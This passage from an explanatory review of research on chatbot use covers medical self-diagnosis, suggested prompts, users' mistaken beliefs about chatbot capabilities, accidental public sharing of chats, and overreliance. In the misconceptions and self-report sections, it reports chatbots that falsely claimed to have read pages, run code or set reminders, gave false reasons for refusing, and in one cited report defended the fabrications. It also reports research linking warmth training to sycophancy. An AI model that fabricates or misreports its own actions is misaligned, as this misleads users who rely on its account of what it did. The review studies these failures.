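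The later loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct. This was little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Both losses fit the gulf of envisioning. Patients may not know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them, and they may not recognise the right answer alongside a wrong one. The models were capable of diagnosis, but to get one, users had to describe the symptoms fully and tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and most participants could not do both.

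The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they received a complete case written by doctors. Participants were also role-playing, and a person with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it worse. More importantly, Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three they tested. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Extra medical knowledge would probably add little in these scenarios, because the old models already named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full facts. A model that asked for the missing symptoms and made clear which of its suggestions was most likely could help much more.

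Developers may not notice this kind of failure in their own tests. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the real participants. The simulated patients also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

### Suggested prompts and onboarding

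Suggested prompts most directly help users imagine what they could ask. Subramonyam and colleagues credit ChatGPT's example prompts with narrowing the capability gap but consider them too general to plan with. The note-taking app Notion goes further. The "Change tone" command in its AI menu offers choices such as "Professional" and "Casual", so users see both a possible task and words for directing it.

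*Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) describes a workplace assistant that suggests questions based on the current session and on what users in general have been asking. In the evaluation, people rated discoverability separately from usefulness and relevance. This makes sense because a suggestion that only continues what the user is already doing can be useful without helping them discover anything.

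Most people seem to like suggestions. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), 24 participants, or 80 percent, appreciated the suggestions they saw while writing prompts, and four found them distracting or annoying. People who received more suggestions also reported more mental effort. The suggestions may not have caused this, since the designs that offered the most suggestions also aimed to draw out longer prompts. A two-week diary study of 18 people by the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, found that suggested follow-up prompts were valuable in most types of conversation, according to Willison's summary in *The 6 Types of Conversations with Generative AI*. The study also found that people who typed a few keywords, as if into a search engine, were often new to chatbots and needed more guidance.

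Users' liking a suggestion is weak evidence that they learned from it. A better test would be to show suggestions to half of a group of newcomers for two weeks, remove the suggestions, and then count how many new kinds of task each half tries.

Zhu and colleagues propose adding a gallery of sample conversations to a user's first few sessions. Today's "try this" buttons suggest tasks someone might want to do, while the gallery would show different ways to do them, such as giving direct instructions, brainstorming together or assigning the model a role. The researchers also suggest that a chatbot could offer to show a more structured example when it detects the same indirect phrasing in task after task.

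The case for a gallery rests on findings that users settle into their wording early and that those whose early use is varied stay longer. But a gallery may change little if users bring their habits with them. How long people stay is also a better measure of the company's success than of the user's. Zhu and colleagues themselves warn against disrupting habits that serve people well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well.

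### Models that propose the next step

A chatbot can also make suggestions in its replies. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to help people who do not yet know what they want. Asking such a person what tone an essay should have does not help, but showing them two drafts in different tones may help them decide.

The training used a language model to simulate a user whose preferences formed a tree, from vague to specific. At first the simulated user might only be able to say that a poem should include an animal. If the model offered a draft about a dog, the user could then express a preference for a pet, and after that for a cat. Each reply was rewarded for the number of preferences it brought out, minus a penalty for excessive length. Instructing a model to behave this way without training it was less reliable. Llama, one of the two models, responded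 to the instruction by asking questions the simulated user could not yet answer, and it scored worse than with no instruction.

Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of the other model. Among users of the trained version, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the original with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained version led the original by one person. Its users did spend less time on the task. Some said it anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

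Any system that offers options also influences what people choose. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the simulated user could discover only preferences already in its tree, so the model's proposals could not add new ones. They acknowledge that real users may begin with no direction, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. For example, someone who asks for an animal poem and is shown a dog may happily settle on a cat without ever considering a heron.

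Experimental evidence of such influence comes from writing assistants. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), some people wrote an essay with an assistant whose suggestions were mostly positive about the subject, others had a critical assistant, and a control group had none. The positive assistant's suggestions often mentioned global connectivity, while the critical assistant's often mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness. Participants' essays leaned the same way as the suggestions they received, though less consistently. A chatbot's closing offer proposes a new task rather than text for an essay, but in both cases people respond to an idea already in front of them.

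Such offers have become a large part of ordinary use. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user took up at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent over the study period, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of exchanges and passed one over in 24.6 percent, so they accepted about 43 percent of the suggestions.

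These figures overstate how often ChatGPT led people somewhere new. The researchers counted any follow-up question or request for information at the end of a reply, so a cook who answers "How many people are you feeding?" counts as having followed a suggestion. They also used GPT-4o to label the conversations, and it was right 75 percent of the time for this category. Even so, people who accept two offers in five are letting the system choose much of what they discuss. The offers also vary in quality. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), a paper on generating suggested queries for chatbots, warns that models can invent content, repeat generic suggestions or take a conversation off course.

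Offering several directions at once leaves more of the choice to the user. *PromptHelper* (2026) presents a writing chatbot with a button that brings up a list of suggested next prompts, for example to rewrite a passage, adapt it for another audience or explain it. Users can copy a prompt and change it. Because the list appears only on request, it is easier to ignore than an offer at the end of every reply, but people who never press the button will learn nothing from it.

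## Mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot can and will do

Suggestions show users a few things they can ask for. Users infer the rest from whatever the product happens to show them, and they often get it wrong.

### Mental models and the system image

People use their mental model of a system, their working belief about what it does, to predict how it will respond. The model has to be good enough to use, but it is rarely accurate. Someone who thinks a chatbot searches the web will expect it to know last night's football results. *Some Observations on Mental Models* (Norman, 1983) describes people thinking aloud while doing arithmetic on pocket calculators. They always pressed CLEAR before a new problem, usually several times. Only one of the three types of calculator needed this, but people did it on all of them. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people confuse similar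 devices, and that they keep habits they know are unnecessary because pressing an extra key is easier than remembering which machine needs it.

Users cannot question the designer, so they build their mental model of a product from what Norman calls the *system image*: how the product looks, what they remember of similar products, and what they have read in advertisements, articles and manuals. Norman once owned a refrigerator with a single thermostat and a single cooling unit. One control set the thermostat, and the other divided the cold air between the freezer and refrigerator compartments. But the controls were labelled "freezer" and "refrigerator", so the obvious conclusion was that each set the temperature of its own compartment. Norman could hardly discover the real design by experiment, because every adjustment took 24 hours to settle.

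A chatbot's system image is unusual because it includes the chatbot's own statements about itself. Hoefer adds in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* that the designers of such products do not fully understand the language model themselves.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), 20 students used Microsoft's Copilot inside the Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most commonly, they pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This was close to the truth, and messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", which appeared while they waited, encouraged this belief. They were less sure how Copilot chose its information. Most thought it went by popularity, but some meant clicks, some meant search rankings, and one thought that other users had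 rated the answers.

These beliefs affected what the students typed. Some wrote long prompts because they thought more detail would produce a more detailed answer, while others split up their questions because they thought Copilot missed things in long prompts. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording.

### Eight missing capabilities in 11,429 conversations

Treating the chatbot as a search engine worked fairly well with Copilot. It would have failed with a chatbot that had a similar text box but no search tool. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied such a chatbot, the free Hugging Face service whose logs Zhu and colleagues also used. The service's published source code confirmed that it handled only text and had no web search, file uploads, code interpreter or memory of earlier conversations.

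The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. They had language models flag clear and doubtful cases of eight kinds of request that would make sense only if the chatbot had a capability it lacked. At least one researcher then read each remaining candidate. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the team had 754 conversations, and 450 of them contained at least one such request.

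| What the request presupposed | Example | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a web page or other online source | Learning a method from a linked page | 221 | 25.3% |
| Calculating like a calculator | Evaluating an integral | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | Testing whether a program works | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing something other than text | Drawing a horse with three heads | 62 | 62.9% |
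| Remembering an earlier conversation | Repeating an instruction from last time | 8 | Not reported |
| Acting on the user's own computer | Copying code to the clipboard | 7 | Not reported |
| Knowing about software newer than its training data | Updating code for the latest version of a library | 6 | 0% |
| Obeying a command to clear the conversation | Typing "clear" | 5 | 0% |

The counts add up to more than 450 because some conversations contained more than one kind. The 450 conversations are about 4 percent of those screened, but this is not a reliable estimate of how common such requests were. The screening models discarded many candidates that no human read, and the researchers chose to search only for kinds that leave clear traces. They had tried a longer list earlier, but the people labelling the conversations agreed only moderately.

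Of the 450 conversations, 138 (30.7 percent) contained an explicit refusal. The researchers found these by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed less direct admissions that the model couldn't help. They gave examples of the other responses but did not count them. Some answers came with a qualification. In one, the model wrote a program to extract data from a page it had never seen, made up the names of the page's elements, and added that the real names would depend on the site. Sometimes the model did a different task from the one requested, such as writing a Python script for someone who wanted a number.

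The model also falsely claimed to have followed requests to read a page or run a program. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which added up to 389. The model wrote a script and displayed its supposed output, two sets of four numbers. Both sets do add up to 389, but each includes a number that was not on the user's list.

The 312 conversations without an explicit refusal include qualified answers and easy sums that the model could get right, so they are not all fabrications. Still, among the common kinds of request, refusals were most frequent for images, which are hard to fake in a text-only chat. Part of that difference comes from the labelling rules. For images, calculations and code, the researchers left out users who seemed content with a script, which raised the share of refusals among the rest.

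### What a request reveals about a belief

Users don't necessarily believe a chatbot can do what they ask of it, so chat logs are weaker evidence of users' beliefs than they may seem. Someone who pastes in a link may be testing whether the chatbot can open it. Others paste in a whole homework assignment without considering which parts a chatbot can do. O'Brien and colleagues thought that pasted coursework might be present in 27 percent of the conversations asking for images or other non-text output and 31 percent of those asking for calculations.

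A user's false belief can also fail to show in the conversation. A beginner who asks what a three-line program prints, and gets the right answer, may go on believing that the chatbot ran the program. Occasionally the user's next message shows what they believed. One user asked for a picture of a mathematical function, received Python code, and replied that they wanted the plot drawn directly in the chat window, so they had evidently expected a plot.

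These conversations took place in 2023 and 2024. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so pasting a link is often sensible, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that several of their eight kinds of misconception would not be mistaken beliefs about a current product with those tools. Their counts are therefore weak evidence about ChatGPT in late 2026. They are still relevant to deployments without those tools, such as an employer's chatbot that can access the company's files but not the web.

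Outdated beliefs can also lead users to underestimate a chatbot. Hoefer cites research by Kate Moran on people who found early versions of Siri and Alexa to be poor assistants and did not try anything more ambitious after the assistants improved. Someone who found in 2023 that a chatbot could not open links may still be copying articles into the chat box.

### How a false belief forms

The following example combines several conversations from O'Brien and colleagues' study. A student pastes in a link to an article about combining forecasting methods and asks for a summary.

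1. The application adds the message to the list and sends it to the model. There is no browser tool, so nothing fetches the article. The model receives the link only as a string of characters.
2. Links often contain words from an article's title. From those words and the request, the model generates the kind of summary that such an article might have.
3. The reply looks just like a summary of an article the system has read. In one real case it introduced "key points from the linked website" and then described a different method from the one on the page.
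4. The student has not read the article, which is why they wanted a summary, and finds the reply plausible.
5. The next week, the student pastes in another link.

The reply has created a false affordance by leading the student to believe that this chatbot reads linked pages. The student is likely to trust the summary as they would trust the article.

Users who notice a mistake may still think that the model opened the page and read it badly. One user who knew the article objected that the summary was about something else and supplied the correct title. Another, who had given the model a website with an example, asked where it was "reading those code". Telling users plainly that the model cannot browse is more useful, and some who were told this then pasted in the text themselves.

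O'Brien and colleagues checked whether users repeated their requests in later conversations, using IP addresses to tell users apart. Of 144 users who expected the chatbot to read online material, 26 made such a request in more than one conversation. None of the 62 who asked for images or other non-text output repeated theirs. The researchers suggest that people correct a belief when they can see the request fail. The logs are also consistent with another explanation, that people who got a refusal may have moved to another service, while those who got a convincing fabrication had a reason to come back.

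### Asking the chatbot about itself

Users who are unsure what a chatbot can do might ask it, as some of the Hugging Face users did. But the model generates this answer in the same way as any other, and it cannot inspect the application around it. If a system or developer message lists a browser tool, the model has good information about whether it can browse. Otherwise it has to rely on its training data, which may describe other AI systems or the same model in a different product. No message lists what it does badly, so a question like "How good are you at tax law?" is even less likely to get a reliable answer.

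Models also misreport what they have done. When a user of the Hugging Face service asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, the chatbot confirmed one for 2 p.m., though it could not send one. Another user, playing a chess-like game, told it to call a random-number function and got several supposed results. The model described the numbers as "purely hypothetical examples" only after persistent questioning.

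The model's stated reasons for declining a request could also be wrong. It once declined to extract data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the relevant limit was that it had no internet access. A user who believed this would have mistaken a technical limit for a rule. In another conversation, the model said a probability was too complex to work out by hand, then produced an approximate answer when the user insisted. After that, a user could reasonably doubt the model the next time it said it couldn't do something.

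More capable models have had the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2025 report by the research organisation Transluce, which found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defended the fabrications when users challenged them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a separate category for messages in which an assistant misrepresents its own capabilities, such as by claiming to perform physical tasks or promising to keep information private.

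Running a small test on a chatbot is usually more informative than asking it what it can do. Someone who wants to know whether it opens links can give it a link to a page they have just read, preferably one whose address doesn't reveal its contents. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that makers also show capabilities outside the conversation, with icons or a standard specification sheet. They think it may be more important to show which common features are missing, because users tend to overestimate automated assistants.

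A greyed-out browser icon would show users that a chatbot has a browsing function that is currently unavailable. But as Norman points out in *Design as Communication*, greyed-out commands don't show why a function is unavailable or how to make it available. The information would also have to be somewhere users already look, since they may not ask for it. None of the 20 participants in Seymour and colleagues' study asked Copilot how it produced its answers or what would happen to their data.

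### Private conversations made public

People can also be wrong about who will see a conversation. Who can see it depends on the product's controls, and in 2025 users of two large chatbots misread those controls.

Meta launched its Meta AI app in April 2025 with a public Discover feed, where people could see and adapt other users' prompts. The feed partly addressed the problem of not knowing what to ask. Meta (2025) promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". By June the feed contained confessions, medical information and legal problems. According to Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025), people were pressing Share without realising that it could publish the chat, and some seemed to think that it saved the chat privately. MediaPost's *Meta AI Personal Chats Appearing In Public Search Feed* describes a man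 who asked the chatbot to delete his phone number, which became public instead. He seems to have believed that the chatbot could delete it and that nobody else would see the request.

Meta said chats were private by default, according to a BBC story carried by Graphic Online as *Meta AI searches made public*. The app also displayed a message that posted prompts were "public and visible to everyone". In its petition *Meta* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation wanted the app to use the phone's standard sharing menu, which people would recognise, and to notify anyone who had already posted publicly.

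ChatGPT's version looked more cautious. A user who created a link to a conversation saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note below that this allowed it to appear in web searches. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. OpenAI at first considered the labelling "sufficiently clear" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*) but soon removed the option. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that had given people too many opportunities to share things by accident. According to the fuller statement in Search Engine Land, users had to opt in twice, by choosing a chat to share and then ticking the box.

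Users could misunderstand the option in ChatGPT's sharing dialog that allowed a chat to appear in web searches. In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*, Willison (2025) explains that users had to know that a link can be hard to guess yet open to anyone who has it, that "web searches" meant public search engines such as Google, not a search function within ChatGPT, and that websites can influence which of their pages those engines list. Willison adds that hardly anyone would want a private chat to appear in Google, so a sensible person might conclude that the option meant something else. Fast Company suggested that people may only have meant to send a chat to friends or family.

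Willison thought Meta's wording was much clearer. Its "Post to feed" button came with an explanation that anyone could see the conversation. But he took his screenshot in August and noted that Meta might have changed the text recently, so the screenshot is weak evidence of what users misread in June.

Nobody has established how many of these people made a mistake. Some of the 4,500 conversations may have been public on purpose, and Fast Company's search may have missed others. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so the search found about one conversation per 155,000 users. With that many users, even a very rare misunderstanding can expose thousands of people. A click or a pasted link is weak evidence of what the person thought would happen, even though both companies could truthfully say that users had chosen to share.

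### Other metaphors and narrower tools

*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) traces many false beliefs to the chat window's resemblance to a messaging app, including its artificial pauses. In January 2026, Claude's notice that it was an AI and could make mistakes appeared in the smallest type on the screen. The paper calls for interfaces that make the differences from a person more obvious, for example with loading animations that show how the model produces its text. Its existing examples include a boombox that uses AI to make music to suit a person's dancing, and a feathered parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that the words are imitation.

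These are design ideas that So and colleagues did not test on users. Their diagnosis is plausible, but a model that writes fluently in the first person would probably seem human in any interface, so changing the interface may not help much.

Hoefer's study also suggests that thinking of the system as a person can be useful. Eighteen people tried versions of TellTime, a calendar that turns a spoken account of someone's day into entries. Some talked to it as they would to a friend, and one pictured the AI as a "helpful little guy in the computer". Others dictated one stiff sentence at a time, a habit they had learned from using Siri or Zoom's transcription. Computer science students were the most cautious. TellTime could usually handle long, rambling accounts with events out of order, so those who spoke naturally had a more accurate idea of its abilities. But thinking of it as a person would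 mislead them if they expected it to sympathise with a bad day.

The search-engine metaphor has similar limits. Some participants in Seymour and colleagues' study suspected, without evidence, that advertisers had paid to appear among Copilot's sources, as they do in search results. According to notes for an MIT course, *User Interface Design & Implementation*, metaphor is probably the hardest way to make an interface learnable.

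A different approach is to change what the product does. Essence of Software, a website on software design, argues for this using the example of Norman's refrigerator. If the manufacturer had relabelled the controls "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio", the labels would no longer have misled the owner about how the refrigerator worked, but setting the temperature would have been just as hard. The owner needed different controls, and Norman's next refrigerator had an independent one for each compartment. By the same reasoning, a company could replace a text box that may or may not open links with a page summariser that has a field for the link and shows an error if the page does not load. Users would then have much less to guess about.

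The usual reply is that general text input makes these systems useful. A company can build a separate tool only for a task that someone has thought of, whereas a chatbot's users keep bringing new ones. Some of Hoefer's participants tested TellTime by telling it to move every event by an hour, without having to find a button for it. This is a strong argument for keeping a text box for unplanned tasks, but it doesn't justify accepting a link the system cannot open and returning a summary anyway. A company can add an error message and still let users type any request.

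TellTime combines the two approaches. People can say what they like, and the system turns this into ordinary calendar entries, which they can correct by hand in the version that offers both kinds of input. If the system has misunderstood when breakfast was, the user can see the mistake straight away. Hoefer's study had a small sample and did not measure how accurate people's mental models became, so the benefit is still a reasonable guess. The design also suits only tasks whose results users can check at a glance, which includes creating a calendar entry but not summarizing an article they haven't read.

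## Relying on answers too much or too little

A user who knows that a chatbot has no browser won't believe its summary of a linked article. Knowing a chatbot's limits helps less with tasks it usually does well but sometimes gets wrong, such as answering questions about tax, medicine or history. Users then have to decide whether to act on each answer.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, while *reliance* is an action. A gardener trusts a chatbot if she expects its pruning advice to be good, and relies on it when she follows that advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in their research review, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, that trust and reliance do not always go together. People may follow a chatbot they doubt to save time, or check an answer from one they trust because a mistake would be serious.

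Surveys of trust can mislead. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who had seen messages about the risks of using language models for health information reported less trust than people who had not (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale). But the two groups were about equally confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the answers.

*Overreliance* can be measured as the share of wrong answers that a user accepts, and *underreliance* as the share of right answers that a user rejects. The same person can do badly on both. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) scores people's feedback on AI output in much the same way, counting the errors they miss and the doubts they raise about sound output.

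### One hundred answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its user cannot look anything up and, without the chatbot, would get half of those 80 right and half of the other 20.

| What the user does | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Rejects half the answers at random | 50% | 50% | 65 |
| Rejects half the wrong answers and no right ones | 50% | 0% | 85 |
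| Rejects every answer | 0% | 100% | 50 |

Suppose an AI system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get half of them right. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 80 right. If the user instead rejects half the answers at random and works out those questions alone, overreliance halves, because the user accepts 10 wrong answers rather than 20. But the total falls to 65 right answers, 40 from the system and 25 from the user.

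If a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user who rejects an answer then decides correctly half the time, the number of right decisions is 90 − 40*u* − 10*o*, where *u* is the share of right answers the user rejects (underreliance) and *o* is the share of wrong answers the user accepts (overreliance). A percentage point of underreliance reduces right decisions four times as much as a point of overreliance, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones. For a user who used to accept everything, halving overreliance increases the number of right decisions only if the user rejects fewer than ten of the 80 right answers. If the chatbot gets 98 answers right, the user can't reject any of them.

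Lowering users' trust in all of a chatbot's answers can therefore make their decisions worse, and will whenever the chatbot is right more often than the user and the user can't tell which answers are wrong. It could help a user who knows more than the chatbot. Comparing only how often each is right also treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a patient might gladly reject several correct doses to avoid one dangerous one.

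*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes matching the help to how much the user trusts the AI. Users with low trust would see reasons why the AI's prediction may be right, and users with high trust would see reasons why it may be wrong. This is meant to reduce overreliance without an equal rise in underreliance.

### Which features of chat encourage overreliance

Researchers have blamed several features of chatbots for overreliance: fluent prose, a tone that stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong, friendliness, long answers, and giving one answer where a search engine gives a list. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

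The effect of fluency is hard to test separately from that of content, because smoother wording usually changes the content too. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers rated scientific texts about artificial sweeteners before and after AI systems had passed them on many times. They found the later versions more credible, whether the original had been cautious or assertive. But the later versions did not increase their intention to use sweeteners, so the study is evidence that readers trust AI prose, not that they act on it.

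People often hesitate when they are unsure, and an AI system that answers everything in the same tone doesn't give users that clue. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tone on 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw one moral judgement by an AI model about a picture and a short text, along with the model's reasoning. The researchers put an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into some of the reasoning, and made the wording hedged, neutral or confident. Participants noticed 69 percent of the contradictions and 66 percent of the inventions, but only 39 percent of the omissions. They also reported an error in 15.5 percent of the cases where the reasoning was sound.

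Confident wording reduced the odds that a reader reported an error by about 39 percent compared with neutral wording. Readers' agreement with the judgement and their stated trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the effect. The estimate includes cases where the reasoning was sound, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some correct reports of errors.

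Users may be able to learn from experience which chatbots to believe if they find out which answers were correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right assistant persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 percent, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

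An ordinary chatbot is not instructed to defend falsehoods, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Feedback probably matters there too. A programmer learns within seconds that a line of code fails, but someone who asks about pension rules at 35 may not discover a mistake until retirement. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation was substantially more persuasive than a single line stating the assistant's answer. Conversation adds arguments, replies to objections and sometimes flattery, which was the tactic most closely associated with success, so fluency alone cannot explain why people were persuaded.

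A search engine's list can at least show that sources disagree. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched products with either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on a language model. Those with the language model finished faster and asked fewer, more complex questions. They chose about as accurately as the others when its information was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Spatharioti and colleagues, apparently a later version of this research, in which users of the language model tended to accept the first answer they got. Neither version isolates the effect of getting a single answer, because the tools also differed in how they presented information and how much effort they took.

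### Long answers, explanations and links

Long explanations make people more confident in an answer but don't help them judge whether it is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate how likely it was that various answers from language models were right. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, produced more confidence than short ones of 24 to 34 words. On a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave no reasons.

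In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary model called Theta supplied an answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links to sources, both or neither. The table converts the results into the two rates, and its last column applies them to a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time.

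| What came with the answer | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right decisions per 100 if 80 answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 58.1 |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 66.0 |
| Links | 68.2% | 26.6% | 65.1 |
| An explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% | 68.5 |

Explanations led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. With a fairly accurate chatbot, the added right answers would outnumber the added wrong ones, a benefit that is missed if one counts only overreliance. Every figure in the last column is below the 80 that a user would reach by accepting every answer. The column is only an illustration, because people might have trusted Theta more if it had been right more often. Kim and colleagues also chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

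Links reduced both kinds of mistake, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the answer was wrong, people who clicked were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, 69.7 percent compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. The wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half.

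### Friendly chatbots and the decision to check

Warmth could increase overreliance by making a model give more wrong answers, or by making users more willing to accept them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found evidence that warm models give more wrong answers. They trained five models to write more warmly and tested them on questions with known answers. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 11.9 points higher when the person asking said they were sad. When three of the models were instead trained on the same conversations in a cold style, they performed about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the extra errors.

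Yazan and colleagues studied the second possibility with human users. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which passed the test later but became better known for it.

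Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a Google search or visit any other site, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Some had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that gave the same information with emojis, praise for the question and an offer to explore the topic further.

Yazan and colleagues found that 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but they counted messages to the same chatbot as fact-checking. While 27.6 percent of participants opened no page, only 13 percent neither opened a page nor wrote to the chatbot. That leaves about 15 percent, or 29 people, who checked the chatbot's answers only by writing to the chatbot. Asking again can expose an inconsistency, but it is a poor test if the error came from a misleading web page, because the chatbot may find the same page again.

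Whether people checked other sources seemed to be a matter of habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 never opened any. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to write to this one and less likely to consult anything else.

Participants who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, whereas those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. This is weak evidence for checking one AI with another, because the study put ordinary search at a disadvantage. The researchers had chosen each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading one in search results.

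The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer (2.1 times the odds), and the estimate for right answers was almost as large (1.9 times). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that only the effect for wrong answers was statistically significant, but the estimate for right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more with whatever the chatbot says, which would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance. Warmth did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because people who rejected a wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

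People who trusted chatbots more likewise did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong, and over the six questions the differences cancelled out. If the chatbot had been right four times in five, people who trusted it more would probably have done better overall.

The 87 percent is probably higher than the share of people who check answers in daily life. Every question page had a search button, and most people who started the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with all six answers and finished in under five minutes. This was a reasonable way to exclude people who were not trying, but it may also have excluded some of the most overreliant participants.

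### What laboratory tasks miss

Most of these experiments end with participants choosing between a few options that a researcher can mark right or wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier research on overreliance used such tasks, and the review by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues explains what these tasks leave out.

Everyday conversations often have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects an answer. Suppose a woman planning a move to Lisbon asks a chatbot where to live. She ignores the budget it suggests, questions its claims about schools, and ten messages later is comparing flats in the four districts it listed first. She has rejected much of its advice, but its first list still determines where she looks. A score based on whether she accepts or rejects the final recommendation would not capture that influence. It would also work poorly for Bean and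 colleagues' medical conversations, where the models often mixed right and wrong suggestions.

Even in a simple task, users may agree with an AI without relying on it, because they may already have held the same view. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants would surely have chosen the wrong answer even without Theta. One remedy is to ask people for their own answer first and count how often they switch, as Jones and colleagues did. For writing, the review suggests measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version, and for long conversations, tracking how much the user adopts from one turn to the next.

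Questions about a career or a marriage may have no right answer against which researchers can check advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues propose judging reliance by outcomes instead, such as whether people achieved their goals, if necessary weeks later. That would bring research closer to what users care about. But outcomes also depend on luck, so researchers would need to follow many users before they could tell whether poor judgement was to blame for bad results.

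Short experiments also cannot show whether people lose skills they no longer practise. The review distinguishes overreliance, which is a mistake in a particular case, from a lasting dependence on AI for things people could do themselves. It concedes that the known harms outside the laboratory are often isolated incidents, such as when lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. It attributes this to a lack of good ways to measure overreliance in ordinary use. That may be right, but without such measures nobody knows how common overreliance is.

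### Are missing instructions to blame?

The lack of instructions in a chat box offers a tempting explanation for overreliance:

1. A chatbot comes with few instructions about what it does badly.
2. Without such instructions, users cannot tell which answers are likely to be wrong.
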